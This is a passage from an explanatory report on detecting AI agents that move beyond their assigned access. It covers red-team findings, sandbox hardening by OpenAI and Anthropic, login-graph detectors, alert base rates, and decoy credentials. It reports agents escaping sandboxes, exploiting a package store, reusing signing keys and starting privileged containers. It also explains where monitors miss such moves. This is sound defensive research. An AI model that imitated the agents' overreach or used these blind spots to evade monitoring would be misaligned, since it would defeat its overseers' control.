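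| Infrastructure organisation, published in November 2024 | A hidden command page left on a web server by an earlier security test | A shared drive with 61 private keys and a certificate, then management servers | Nearly every Windows machine and several sensitive systems | Much of the activity on Linux after a tip from CISA, but little on Windows |
| Government services organisation, published in 2026 | Default passwords, then fraudulent emails from an internal address | Default settings that let ordinary users obtain certificates in other people's names | The whole Windows network, sensitive systems and cloud services | Tools raised alerts, but nobody responded |
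| Water utility, published in 2026 | A fraudulent foothold that defenders removed, then assumed access | Accounts with too many permissions, including a cloud account that needed only a password | The whole Windows network, sensitive systems and cloud services | Staff isolated three machines within 20 minutes |

The two shared drives worked much like the package store in the example. In the November 2024 case, the drive held the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. By default, an administrator of one connected machine cannot read everyone's files on such a drive, but CISA found that the organisation had switched off this protection to accommodate a few old systems. Control of one web server therefore gave the team every key on the drive, including two that belonged to accounts with full control of hundreds of servers.

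Tools meant to protect or manage a network can also give an intruder a way to move between its machines. At the federal agency, a security scanner used the same account to log in to every server in one part of the network. Once the team captured that account's password, it controlled that whole part.

Missing or blocked paths between systems also stopped or delayed the team, even when it had taken over much of the surrounding network. The team could not get from the federal agency's Unix servers to its Windows network until it tricked an employee there, because it had no credentials that worked on both. Multifactor authentication prompts kept it out of one sensitive system in 2022. In the November 2024 case, it never found a route to the network that held the organisation's industrial devices.

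The water utility's defenders stopped the first intrusion in CISA's test, and *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports the result as a success. As eWeek explains, CISA then continued the test as if an attacker were already inside, and still took over the Windows network. Fast response at the edge of a network does not shorten the paths inside it. An AI agent also starts inside, so the second part of the test is the closer comparison.

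Microsoft's cloud lets companies set conditions on when a program's account may log in, as many already do for employees. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that neither of the two organisations CISA's red team tested used this feature for programs, and that the team has never seen an organisation do so in any of its tests. This matters for agents because they often run under such accounts.

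CISA chooses which tests to publish, so the results are not a random sample. The red teams also worked hard to avoid attention, so their success at staying hidden is a poor guide to whether a company would notice an agent. The paths they took are better evidence about agents, because a key on a shared drive works for anyone who finds it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI had blocked its sandboxes from contacting the internet directly, but it had left indirect routes open through shared services. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, except for a service that supplies stored web content for specific jobs. On July 20, it blocked research sandboxes from using the package store, and it later removed the store from that environment. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services.

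OpenAI also requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and another around the cluster. Separate controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own limits. With these measures, the company deliberately makes the third cut from the worked example. It assumes that an agent may take over a sandbox or even a whole cluster, and wants to leave it few ways out.

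Anthropic started similar work in April, before any of the summer's disclosures. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate, so being on the same network is no longer enough. Anthropic also retired some shared internal services and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, which is access they hold even when they don't need it.

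None of this prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, because they began in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that its effort had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. An identity graph should therefore include partners' sandboxes. Anthropic now asks partners to seal their environments, keep the keys for calling the model outside them, and check the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

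Anthropic also found that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. If each of two layers fails in one run out of 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if the same configuration file controls both layers, a single mistake can make both fail, and the second layer adds almost no protection. OpenAI's separate limits at the sandbox and the cluster should help more than two settings in the same place, if no single account can change both.

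### What the restrictions cost

Removing unneeded access reduces what an agent can reach without taking away anything its task requires. After its test, the federal agency removed more than 30% of its service accounts because it judged them unnecessary. Dunagan and colleagues found many administrator rights that people no longer needed, for example because they had changed jobs.

Other cuts interfere with work. Even with machine learning, the organisation could make only 1,745 of Heat-ray's 9,000 proposed changes, about 19%, without disruption. The researchers doubted that anyone could eliminate all of the last 41 dangerous starting points, because administrators have to log in somewhere.

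Doing this quickly across a company takes many engineers and delays other work. Anthropic reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features until teams had met strict criteria. Most teams had met them by early summer. After the incidents, it also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some were still waiting for review at the end of August. Pausing evaluations also carries a safety risk, because developers use them to find out what a model can do before they release it.

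Restricting access is easier to justify for a test that removes a model's safeguards than for an agent that fixes a website. OpenAI originally allowed access to packages and some web content because many research tasks needed them, and it still permits live web access for other research workloads case by case. A company could also set access according to the task. A coding agent that works on public documentation may need the web but no production credentials, while one that maintains a database may need production credentials but no web access.

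Restrictions can also lead agents to overreach by blocking their tasks, as when an OpenAI agent in May could not reach the Google Drive files its task required. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable before they run it. Owners of working agents need to make the same check whenever they remove an access path. If a task depended on that path, they have to supply what the agent needs another way or give it a clear way to stop and report that it can't continue.

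## Finding unusual logins when agents have no stable habits

A company can cut the network paths it doesn't need, but it has to keep the ones its software uses, so it also has to notice when an agent uses one of those to go somewhere it shouldn't. Login records are an obvious place to look. Most operating systems keep them by default, and a typical record contains the time, the account and the machines at each end of the connection.

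### Hopper: tracing a login back to its source

A single login record can look normal even when the login is part of an attack. Suppose an intruder controls Alice's laptop, uses her account to log in to a server, steals Bob's password there and uses it to log in to a database. The record of the database login shows Bob's account and a correct password, and only the earlier records connect that login to Alice's laptop.

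Ho and colleagues designed Hopper to recover this connection. It works in six steps:

1. Hopper discards logins that give no real access, such as those for print jobs, along with routine logins by automated programs.
2. It draws a graph with a node for each machine and an arrow for each login. An identity graph shows where someone could go, whereas this one shows where people went.
3. For each login, it looks for earlier logins into the machine that the login came from. It searches the previous 24 hours, the longest session Dropbox allows, and repeats the search from each machine it finds.
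4. It infers who caused the whole path. If the path starts at a laptop, Hopper assumes the laptop's owner caused it. If the path starts at a server, Hopper uses the account from the earliest login.
5. It checks whether the credentials changed along the path.
6. If they did, it raises an alert when the path includes a machine that the person has not used in the past 30 days.

The 30-day history is a substitute for a list of permissions, because login records do not show which machines a person may open.

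Step 5 does not always have a clear answer. If Bob had also logged in to the server that day, either he or Alice could have caused the login to the database. Hopper scores such paths by how rare their logins are and how often anyone has gone from the starting machine to the final one. It then reports only the most suspicious paths, up to a daily limit that the security team chooses.

Dropbox's records covered 15 months from January 2019 and contained about 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines. Most were by-products of how Windows keeps its logs. Removing these left about 19.5 million logins, of which more than 16 million came from about 30 automated routes. Hopper analysed the remaining 3.5 million.

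The researchers used two months of records to build a history and the other 13 for testing. The test period included one exercise by Dropbox's red team, and the researchers added 326 simulated attacks. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, and raised about nine false alerts a day. An earlier detector by Siadati and Memon, which looks for rare connections, raised nearly eight times as many false alerts when the researchers set it to find the same number of attacks. Hopper missed nine attacks because the records were wrong about a machine or its owner, and nine more because their logins resembled routine ones.

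The simulated attackers collected credentials and used them to reach new machines, which is the behaviour Hopper is designed to detect. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well Hopper would detect movement that needs no new credentials. The red-team exercise is a more independent test, because the team chose its own route and the researchers did not look at its data until they had finished designing Hopper. Hopper ranked that attack as the most suspicious path of the day.

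### Graph learning and the Los Alamos records

Hopper's rules are based on an idea of what an intruder has to do. Graph-learning detectors instead learn which connections are normal on a network and flag those that seem improbable.

King and Huang presented one of the most cited, Euler, in 2022. It divides the login records into periods and draws a graph, or snapshot, for each. *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (2024) explains that Euler combines two kinds of neural network. A graph neural network summarises each machine's connections within a snapshot, and a recurrent network follows how those summaries change from one snapshot to the next. From this, the system estimates how likely each connection is. *Temporal Link Prediction* (2022) gives the usual rule for turning such estimates into alerts:

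flag the connection from machine i to machine j if p(i, j) < ε

Here p(i, j) is the estimated probability that the connection will appear in the next snapshot, and ε is a threshold the defender sets. A lower threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more attacks.

Researchers often test these systems on records that Los Alamos National Laboratory released in 2015. The records cover 58 days on a real network of about 16,000 machines and include a red-team exercise, with some of the team's logins marked as malicious. King and Huang trained Euler on the first 41 hours, before any malicious login, and tested it on the rest.

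Corentin Larroche of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, repeated the test in *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors*. King and Huang had kept only the logins that used NTLM, an authentication protocol the red team happened to use. A real defender would not know which protocol an intruder will choose, so Larroche included every remote login. The data then contained 702 malicious events among 369,569,626.

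| Measure | What it means | Euler as originally reported | Euler in Larroche's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Chance that a random malicious event looks more suspicious than a random harmless one | 99.12% | 97.97% |
| Average precision | Share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all levels of detection | 5.23% | 0.02% |

Even with an AUC near 98%, about 2% of harmless events look more suspicious than a typical malicious one. With almost 370 million events, that is roughly 7.5 million. An average precision of 0.02% corresponds to about one correct alert in 5,000, which is still some 100 times better than picking events at random.

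Larroche also tested Euler on simulated workstation records from DARPA, a US defence research agency. Earlier researchers had counted all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, including its ordinary traffic. When Larroche counted only lateral movement as malicious, Euler's AUC was 52.9%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The detectors may work slightly better in practice than these results suggest, because an intrusion usually contains several movements and an analyst who catches one can find the others. But almost all of the malicious logins in the Los Alamos records came from a single machine in one simulated intrusion, so even a good result there would be weak evidence that a detector could catch other intrusions.

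Newer systems borrow methods from language models. *CyberGFM* (2026) takes random walks through a network's graph and treats each walk as a sentence whose words are machines and connections. It trains a model to fill in hidden words, then uses the model to estimate how likely a connection is. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) also builds on a general model of graphs. Better models can improve the estimates, but an improbable connection may still be harmless.

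The Los Alamos, DARPA and Dropbox records all date from 2020 or earlier, before companies used language models as agents. Tests on these records measure how well a detector separates intruders from employees and conventional scripts, but an overreaching agent may not resemble any of them.

### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson (2000) explained the main obstacle in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical example. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the few mistakes among healthy people far outnumber the real cases. The same calculation for a detector is:

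precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of out-of-scope actions that the detector flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it flags.
- p, the base rate, is the share of all actions that are out of scope.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 20 of them are out of scope, so p is 0.00002. The company's detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

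| | Actions a day | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 20 | 19 |
| In scope | 999,980 | about 1,000 |

Of the 1,019 alerts, 19 are true positives, so precision is just under 2%. If an analyst needs five minutes to check an alert, the company needs about eleven people working eight-hour days to check them all.

Catching all 20 out-of-scope actions would raise precision by only a tenth of a percentage point. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.001% would raise precision to about 66%, because only ten false alerts would remain. This is why Axelsson called the false alarm rate the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

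Hopper's false positive rate was 0.12%, slightly higher than in this example. It was still practical because, after filtering, it examined only about 7,400 logins a day. At the same rate, a million actions a day would produce 1,200 false alerts. Choosing which events to check therefore matters as much as choosing the detector. A company might record a million agent actions a day but far fewer changes of credentials, and checking only those changes would leave analysts far fewer alerts to review.

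In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) raised wider doubts about anomaly detection, arguing that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Ordinary network activity also varies so much that a detector rarely gets a stable picture of what is normal. And an anomaly detector reports only that an event is unusual, when an analyst needs to know whether it is harmful.

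The Dropbox data support the point about variety. Ho and colleagues calculated that alerting on every connection absent from recent history would have produced more than 24,000 alerts, or over 1,600 a month. Such connections arose when employees came back from holiday, took a turn on call or used a service they seldom needed. Their system, Hopper, uses anomaly scores only when the records don't show clearly whether someone switched credentials.

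### Agents without habits

Baselines work best when behaviour repeats. *CyberGFM* gives the example of a user in the human resources part of a network who logs in as an administrator to the server that controls the company's accounts, which stands out because people in human resources normally do other work. But a coding agent might repair a website in the morning and move a database in the afternoon. The second job would look abnormal next to the first even if the agent's owner had assigned both.

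Many agents also exist for only a few minutes, which is too short to build up a history. Hopper treats a direct login from one machine to another as harmless if the account or the source machine is less than a week old, because new employees and new laptops would otherwise cause many false alerts. If a company creates a new account and sandbox for every agent run, this rule exempts all the agents' direct logins.

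Keeping one account for all the agents does not solve the problem. Suppose a company has 300 systems and each agent run needs three of them, chosen more or less at random by its task. After 500 runs, the shared account will have used about 298 of the 300. A rule that flags systems the account has never used will then almost never raise an alert, even when a run enters a system unrelated to its task.

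Service accounts used to be among the easiest to predict. Most of the 30 automated routes that Hopper discarded were for copying files between servers or synchronising code, using accounts with few privileges. Dropbox's security team could approve those routes and stop watching them. An agent may run under the same kind of account but choose a different route each time, so an exemption written for conventional scripts would hide some of its movements.

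A company could instead compare an agent with others doing similar work. Siadati and Memon's detector learns patterns for groups of people, such as engineers in New York logging in to machines in San Francisco. The same method could learn which systems agents normally use to repair websites. It would need an accurate label for each task, and an unusual repair would still look suspicious. Ordinary baselines should work better for an agent with a fixed job, such as compiling the same report every night.

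### Credential switches without hostile intent

Hopper's two signs, switched credentials and new access, do not depend on habits or motives. An agent that uses a key it found to log in to a new system shows both, whether it is helping an attacker or trying to finish a repair.

The table applies both signs to actions described earlier. "New access" means access that the agent's owner did not issue to it.

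| Action | Switched credentials | New access | What login records could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair agent searches other teams' code folders | No | No | Neither sign |
| The repair agent opens the production database with a key it found | Yes | Yes | Both signs, if the database records where the login came from |
| OpenAI's agents leave notes in the package store | No | No | Neither sign |
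| An agent takes control of the machine hosting its sandbox | No | Yes | Possibly nothing, because exploiting a flaw need not involve a login |
| An agent uses a secret from a Hugging Face worker to enter a cluster | Yes | Yes | Both signs, if the records connect the worker to the cluster login |
| OpenAI's agents use a signing key that earlier agents left behind | Yes | Yes | A valid administrator token, with both signs visible only if the records connect it to the run |

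The method therefore works for the clearest cases of lateral movement, but it misses overuse of permitted access and most of what agents do before they log in anywhere. It needs to be paired with other methods, especially ones that compare an agent's actions with its declared task.

Hopper would also need changes, because its rule for new access relies on 30 days of history, which a new agent does not have. But a company knows which credentials it issued to an agent, so it can use that list instead.

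Hopper's treatment of service accounts is a harder problem. Dropbox employees often ran scripts that logged in to other machines under such accounts, for example to start software tests. Hopper ignores these direct logins once the security team has approved the account. But an agent's switch to another service account may be exactly what the security team needs to detect. A company could keep the exemption for conventional scripts but remove it for machines that run agents.

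Removing the exemption would bring back some false alerts. Agents often have good reasons to use more than one credential, such as when a deployment job retrieves a database password from the secret store. People have similar reasons, and of the false alerts Hopper raised after identifying a credential switch with certainty, 41.5% came from administrators setting up laptops. A company can avoid many such alerts by listing the extra credentials permitted for each task, but someone has to write those lists and keep them accurate.

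### Working out which agent acted

Hopper has to infer who caused a login, and shared machines make this difficult. About half of its false alerts on unclear paths came from mistakes in this inference. Many involved gateway servers that several administrators had used recently.

Agents would make the problem worse. If 200 agent runs pass through one server in a day, a suspicious login from that server has 200 possible causes within Hopper's 24-hour window, and if the runs share a credential, it can't be used to tell which one was responsible. If each run lasts no more than half an hour and the runs are evenly spread, a 30-minute window cuts the number to about four. But the shorter window can also miss a real connection, such as when OpenAI's agents used a key that earlier agents had left behind.

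A company can avoid most of this guesswork by giving each run its own short-lived identity:

1. The system that starts the agent creates an identifier for the run and stores it with the task, the owner and the access that the owner has approved.
2. An identity service checks that the program asking for credentials really is that run.
3. The service issues a credential that works only for the approved systems and expires soon after the run should end.
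4. Each system the agent uses records the run's identifier. If that system calls another one on the agent's behalf, it passes the identifier along.
5. When the run ends, the company cancels the credential but keeps the record.

This is still not enough when an agent finds someone else's key. If the repair agent logs in with a production key, the database records the key's account, not the run's identity. The company also has to identify where the login came from, and the simplest way is to give every run its own sandbox.

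| What an investigator wants to know | Shared credential and shared server | Separate identity and sandbox for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Account that logged in | Production database account | Production database account |
| Source of the login | A server used by 200 runs | The sandbox of run 8841 |
| Task | Unknown | Repair the staging server |
| Owner | Unknown | Web team |
| Access issued | Everything that any of the agents needs | Staging server and code repository |

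In the right-hand column, a simple comparison replaces Hopper's difficult inference. Run 8841 used an account that nobody had issued to it and entered a system outside its approved access. The company can see this without any history.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, though mainly to stop agents from coordinating without permission. It also defines a "control incident", which closely matches overreach, as an agent taking significant actions that break its operator's limits when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to.

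Separate identities also let a detector combine weak evidence. Suppose the million daily actions in the earlier example come from 10,000 runs of 100 actions each. If false alerts are independent, only about 46 harmless runs a day will trigger two or more, compared with about 1,000 false alerts in total. A company could investigate those runs first. The true number would probably be higher, because a run with an unusual task may trigger several false alerts for the same reason. The company would also miss an agent whose only suspicious action was opening one database.

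The scheme fails if an agent copies the identity service's signing key, as OpenAI's agents did with the package store's signing key. An outside organisation will also see the run's identifier only if the agent presents it. If the agent logs in to the organisation's website with someone else's password instead, the organisation sees only that person's account and an IP address.

### Standards for agent identity

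Many of the necessary parts already exist. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* recommended treating agents as entities with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. It listed several standards that could help:

- SPIFFE gives running programs an identity that other programs can check.
- OAuth 2.0 lets a user or organisation give a program limited access without sharing a password.
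- DPoP requires a program to prove that it holds a secret key linked to its token, so a copied token is not enough by itself.
- WIMSE, which is still in development, extends program identities across several systems.
- Transaction Tokens, also in development, carry information about who authorised a request from one service to the next, with the aim of narrowing the permissions at each step.

In practice, NIST reports that people often give agents their own passwords, and that companies use permanent keys because these are the quickest way to get an agent working. Many of these keys are stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. Companies also run short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too.

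Work on a standard way of combining the parts for agents is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* proposed a project on the subject. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, one of the NIST paper's questions is whether an agent's identity should be permanent or belong to a specific task. The detection described here needs at least a separate identifier for each task, even if the agent also has a permanent identity.

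The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed up in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In mid-November, NIST was still asking for comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to help decide the project's scope and whether to include a demonstration. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses for AI.

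The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the same problem. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes it as a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco. The OAuth and WIMSE groups met there, and a separate session covered tracing what agents do on other people's behalf.

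Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person using it. A record that connects every action to a task and an owner helps an investigator, but it also shows what the owner was working on and when. A company can reduce this exposure by putting only a random run identifier in ordinary logs and keeping the owner's name in a separate record that few people can open.

Large organisations also have to make their identity systems work together. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government has no unified way to establish an agent's identity across its agencies. An agent that moves between agencies could therefore have a clear identity in one agency's logs and none in the next agency's.

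## Alarms defined in advance: technique rules and decoy credentials

Two kinds of alarm need no history of normal behaviour, so they work even on an agent that started five minutes ago. A technique rule fires when a system records an action that intruders commonly take. A decoy credential is a fake key or account with no legitimate use, and any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm.

### Rules for known techniques

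Security teams write rules for steps that recur across intrusions, many of them techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. One rule might fire on a port sweep, in which a machine tries to connect to many others to see which respond. Another might fire when a program in a container asks the cloud metadata service for the machine's credentials, or when somebody starts a privileged container, which has enough rights to control the machine beneath it. In plain terms, the rule for privileged containers could be:

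| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | The cluster's audit log, which has an entry for every request to create a container |
| Condition | The cluster accepted the request, and the container runs in privileged mode |
| Exceptions | The request came from an approved account, and the container holds approved storage, network or monitoring software |
| Alert | The account, the cluster, the container and the time |

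If this rule had been running on the right cluster at Hugging Face, it would have fired early on July 12, when one of OpenAI's agents started a privileged container. It would not have fired when an agent took control of the virtual machine hosting its own sandbox, because nobody created a container.

The rule's exceptions determine whether a team can handle its alerts. Suppose a company's clusters start 100 privileged containers a day, 95 of them for approved software. Exempting that software leaves a manageable five alerts. If agents then start installing and repairing the software under their own accounts, most of the 95 will trigger alerts too. The company can also exempt the agents' accounts, but then the rule won't flag privileged containers that agents start while doing that work.

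### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

Elastic, which sells security software, matched the stages of the July intrusion to detection rules it already offered. The table lists some of these matches, along with ordinary agent work that could trigger each rule.

| What the agents did | What Elastic's rule looks for | Ordinary work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a dataset worker | A server program starts a command shell or a download tool | Few cases on a dataset worker, but a coding agent starts shells all day |
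| Collected credentials on workers | A program gathers secrets from a machine's settings | An agent checks settings to find out why a service will not start |
| Read a cluster secret with a worker's service account | A service account reads or lists secrets | A deployment agent fetches a database password |
| Started a privileged container | A new privileged container | An agent installs monitoring software |
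| Used stolen cloud credentials elsewhere | One access token appears at several addresses | An agent's job moves to another machine |

This is a vendor's account, written afterwards by people who knew the path the agents had taken. Elastic also replayed the intrusion through its tool for grouping alerts, but with mock data based on public reports. The company does not claim complete coverage. The exercise shows that rules exist for many of the stages, but not that a security team could have picked out the resulting alerts, because Elastic gives no figures for how often harmless activity triggers the same rules.

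Elastic says teams can reduce false alerts from repeated package installations on build machines by taking into account the machine's role and the program that started the installation. It recommends keeping alarms on for credential collection, the use of those credentials and connections to unusual destinations, even when an approved agent is responsible. These activities are rarer than installations and closer to actual harm, so alerts about them are worth more of an analyst's time.

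### Whether the rules transfer to agents

A technique rule matches an action whatever its motive, so it fires on an overreaching agent as readily as on an intruder. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged a port sweep on June 27, during the ExploitGym tests. AISI discovered its July incident through unusual data transfers out of its research systems, though no outsider had attacked them.

Engineering agents legitimately scan networks, install software and create containers, so a rule's value depends on where it runs. A command shell starting on a dataset worker is a strong warning, because the worker has little reason to start one, but the same event in a coding agent's sandbox means almost nothing. A company will usually get more from strict rules on the systems around its agents, such as package stores, secret stores and data workers, than from the same rules inside the sandboxes.

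Rules also miss techniques that nobody has described yet. Nobody could have written a rule in advance for the unknown flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI's agents repeatedly exploited. But their next steps were often familiar. After gaining administrator rights in June, the agents created a new administrator account, an action that is easy to write a rule for and should be rare on a package store.

Some signs could help an analyst tell whether an alert comes from an agent or a person. Elastic lists signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed, including repeated attempts at actions that had already succeeded and skilled steps followed by malformed commands. References to a benchmark also revealed the agents' objective. Elastic recommends using such signs as context for other alerts, not as reasons to block activity, and they are better evidence of who is acting than of whether the action is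 allowed.

### Joining alerts into one story

A single alert about a password file may be harmless, while the same alert shortly after a suspicious download is much more worrying. Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018), in *HOLMES*, built a system that joins such events by tracing which process caused which. It works in five steps:

1. HOLMES collects each machine's audit log, which records when programs start, read files and open connections.
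2. It draws a graph with arrows for the flow of information or control, for example from a downloaded file to the program that opened it.
3. It looks for known techniques in the graph. Most rules have a prerequisite, so reading a password file counts only if HOLMES can trace the program back to an earlier sign of compromise.
4. It discards weak links, meaning those that an attacker could control only by taking over several unrelated programs.
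5. It scores each connected chain and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The score covers seven stages: initial compromise, foothold, privilege escalation, internal reconnaissance, lateral movement, completing the mission and clearing tracks.

score = S₁^1.1 × S₂^1.2 × S₃^1.3 × S₄^1.4 × S₅^1.5 × S₆^1.6 × S₇^1.7

Each S is the severity of the worst step at that stage: 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical, or 1 if nothing happened. Multiplying the values makes a chain that crosses several stages stand out. A medium step of lateral movement scores about 15 on its own, but adding a medium step of reconnaissance raises the score to about 181.

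Milajerdi and colleagues first tested HOLMES on nine attacks by a professional red team against seven machines. The lowest-scoring attack, which was incomplete and caused no damage, scored 608, and the highest-scoring harmless chain scored 338. Any threshold between those scores separates the attacks from the harmless chains perfectly, but the researchers could see that only after they had the scores. A two-week live test on a simulated company network is better evidence, because they fixed the settings beforehand and did not know what the red team would do. They saw no missed attacks. HOLMES raised some false alarms when administrators logged in from untrusted addresses, because it added up the severity of everything the administrators did. Another two weeks with only harmless activity produced no alarms.

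#### An agent in place of an attacker

HOLMES assumes that every machine starts clean and that attacks come from outside. When an agent is working for its owner, there is no initial compromise, so the prerequisites for most later rules are not met and HOLMES never starts building an attack chain.

The owner could fix this by treating the agent itself as the start of a chain. The agent that repaired the staging server, for example, runs a command shell, reads a file that contains a key and connects to the production database. Under HOLMES's rules these are medium steps at the foothold, reconnaissance and lateral movement stages. Together they score about 1,550, which is above the live test's threshold of 1,378, so the agent would raise an alarm. But if the agent had found the staging database's new password in its own folder and used it to connect to that database, as its owner wanted, it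 would have taken the same three kinds of step and got the same score. Administrators caused false alarms in much the same way.

#### Separate sandboxes and outside websites

Tracing also requires a record of each connection between the parts of an attack. Milajerdi and colleagues note that an attack through several entry points can produce separate graphs, which HOLMES joins only if it detects information flow between them. Notes in the package store and outside web services linked the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no process in one sandbox started a process in another.

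OpenAI describes a case in which compromised workers uploaded results to a public Hugging Face dataset. A separate test run then read four of those files without contacting a worker. Process graphs would show that the run visited a public website and that a worker uploaded to one. An investigator would need the website's own records to connect the two events. In this case those records belonged to the victim, but often they will belong to a company whose records neither side can search.

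OpenAI owned the package store, so it could have used the store's log to link runs. But if 1,000 sandboxes list the same folder, one suspicious note there would link all 1,000. A more selective system would link two runs only when they share something specific, such as a credential both found or a folder that one created and the other opened. This requires the separate run identities described earlier and logs that are kept after the sandbox is gone.

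### Decoy credentials and decoy systems

A decoy system, or honeypot, is a fake machine or service that no one needs for real work. Clifford Stoll's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989) describes an early use of invented files to keep an intruder connected while Stoll traced the call. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) lists the book among the sources of the idea, along with a 2013 proposal by Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest to store fake passwords among real ones. A thief who cracks the password file and tries a fake password reveals the theft.

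Decoy credentials apply the same principle to keys and accounts. A defender creates a key that opens nothing of value, plants it and waits for a login attempt. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that a decoy keeps working after someone copies it out of the network, so it can reveal a theft that every other alarm missed. The paper also argues that the decoy has to fit its surroundings, because real credentials reflect the organisation that uses them.

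The blog post *Honeypots for AI Agents* proposes using decoys to catch a company's own agents, by planting fake keys where a straying agent would look. An agent on a developer's machine can often read every credential file there. The post defines one kind of illegitimate behaviour, touching credentials that never came up as part of the task, rather than defining normal behaviour. Fake keys can also go in build systems. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool for placing fake cloud keys in automated build jobs, made by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys.

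False alarms are rare because no one has a legitimate reason to use the decoy key. In the earlier example, a company's agents took 20 out-of-scope actions a day, and a good detector raised 19 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose decoys catch five of the 20 actions and raise one false alarm a day. Five of the six daily alerts are then correct. The decoys miss the other 15 actions, but an analyst can investigate every alert.

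Agents, backup programs and security scanners may read a file containing a decoy key simply because they read every file in a folder. Trying to log in with the key takes a further decision, so it is much stronger evidence of lateral movement. A company could record reads and alert someone only when a login attempt follows.

### Evidence from human attackers

In the Tularosa study, the largest experiment on decoys and human attackers, 123 professional red-team members each attacked a separate copy of a simulated company network. The network had 50 real machines. For about half the participants, it also had 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but resisted every attempt to break in. The researchers warned some participants in both groups that there might be deception on the network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results in *Examining the Efficacy of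 Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) reports that every participant on a network with decoys triggered an alert before exploiting a real machine. Of the commands that named an address, 52% targeted decoys.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because there were as many decoys as real machines. An attacker who chose five machines at random would have about a 97% chance of hitting at least one decoy. A company with five decoys among 500 machines would have only about a 5% chance of catching the same attacker. However, decoys can attract a disproportionate share of attacks. In an earlier case study with a three-person team, decoys made up 19% of the machines on one part of the network but received 83% of the exploits. The team had concentrated on the machines that looked most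 vulnerable.

The warning made the decoys more effective. Warned participants aimed at twice as many decoys as unwarned ones. They were also more reluctant to use stolen credentials. Only 25% of participants with both decoys and a warning tried to, compared with 53% of those with neither.

The participants had little time and no live defenders to evade, and they faced no consequences if they were noticed, so they may have been less careful than real intruders. The study tested decoy machines rather than decoy credentials, so its exact figures do not apply to keys planted for agents.

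### Tests with AI agents

Early results with AI attackers were similar. In *Perry* (2025), researchers had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to steal data from a network. It succeeded in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with various arrangements of decoys. In the runs with decoys, about 90% of its commands went to fake resources. That share is more convincing than the difference in success rates, because both successes would fall among the ten runs without decoys about 6% of the time even if decoys had no effect.

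In a larger test in 2026, Tracebit ran 951 attacks by AI agents on a live cloud environment. Of the agents that became administrators, 95.9% had touched a decoy before their first critical action. The median time to first touch was under two minutes. Telling an agent that deception might be present reduced full compromises from 20% of runs to 3%.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) went beyond detection by testing traps meant to waste attackers' time or steer them away from real targets. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 ordinary runs and in 13 of 70 runs with all the traps in place. The company acknowledges that it is biased and that more capable models are harder to deceive. With all the traps in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs. An owner should also hesitate to use misleading material around its own agents, because they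 might believe it. One of the traps was a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys, and a repair agent that believed such a report might leave a broken server alone.

Ghifiardi tested where a decoy has to be. In the first runs, an agent could find a real key on a page that a careless developer might have left exposed, and there were decoys elsewhere. It ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the protected records. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a different small model, 20 in each of three arrangements:

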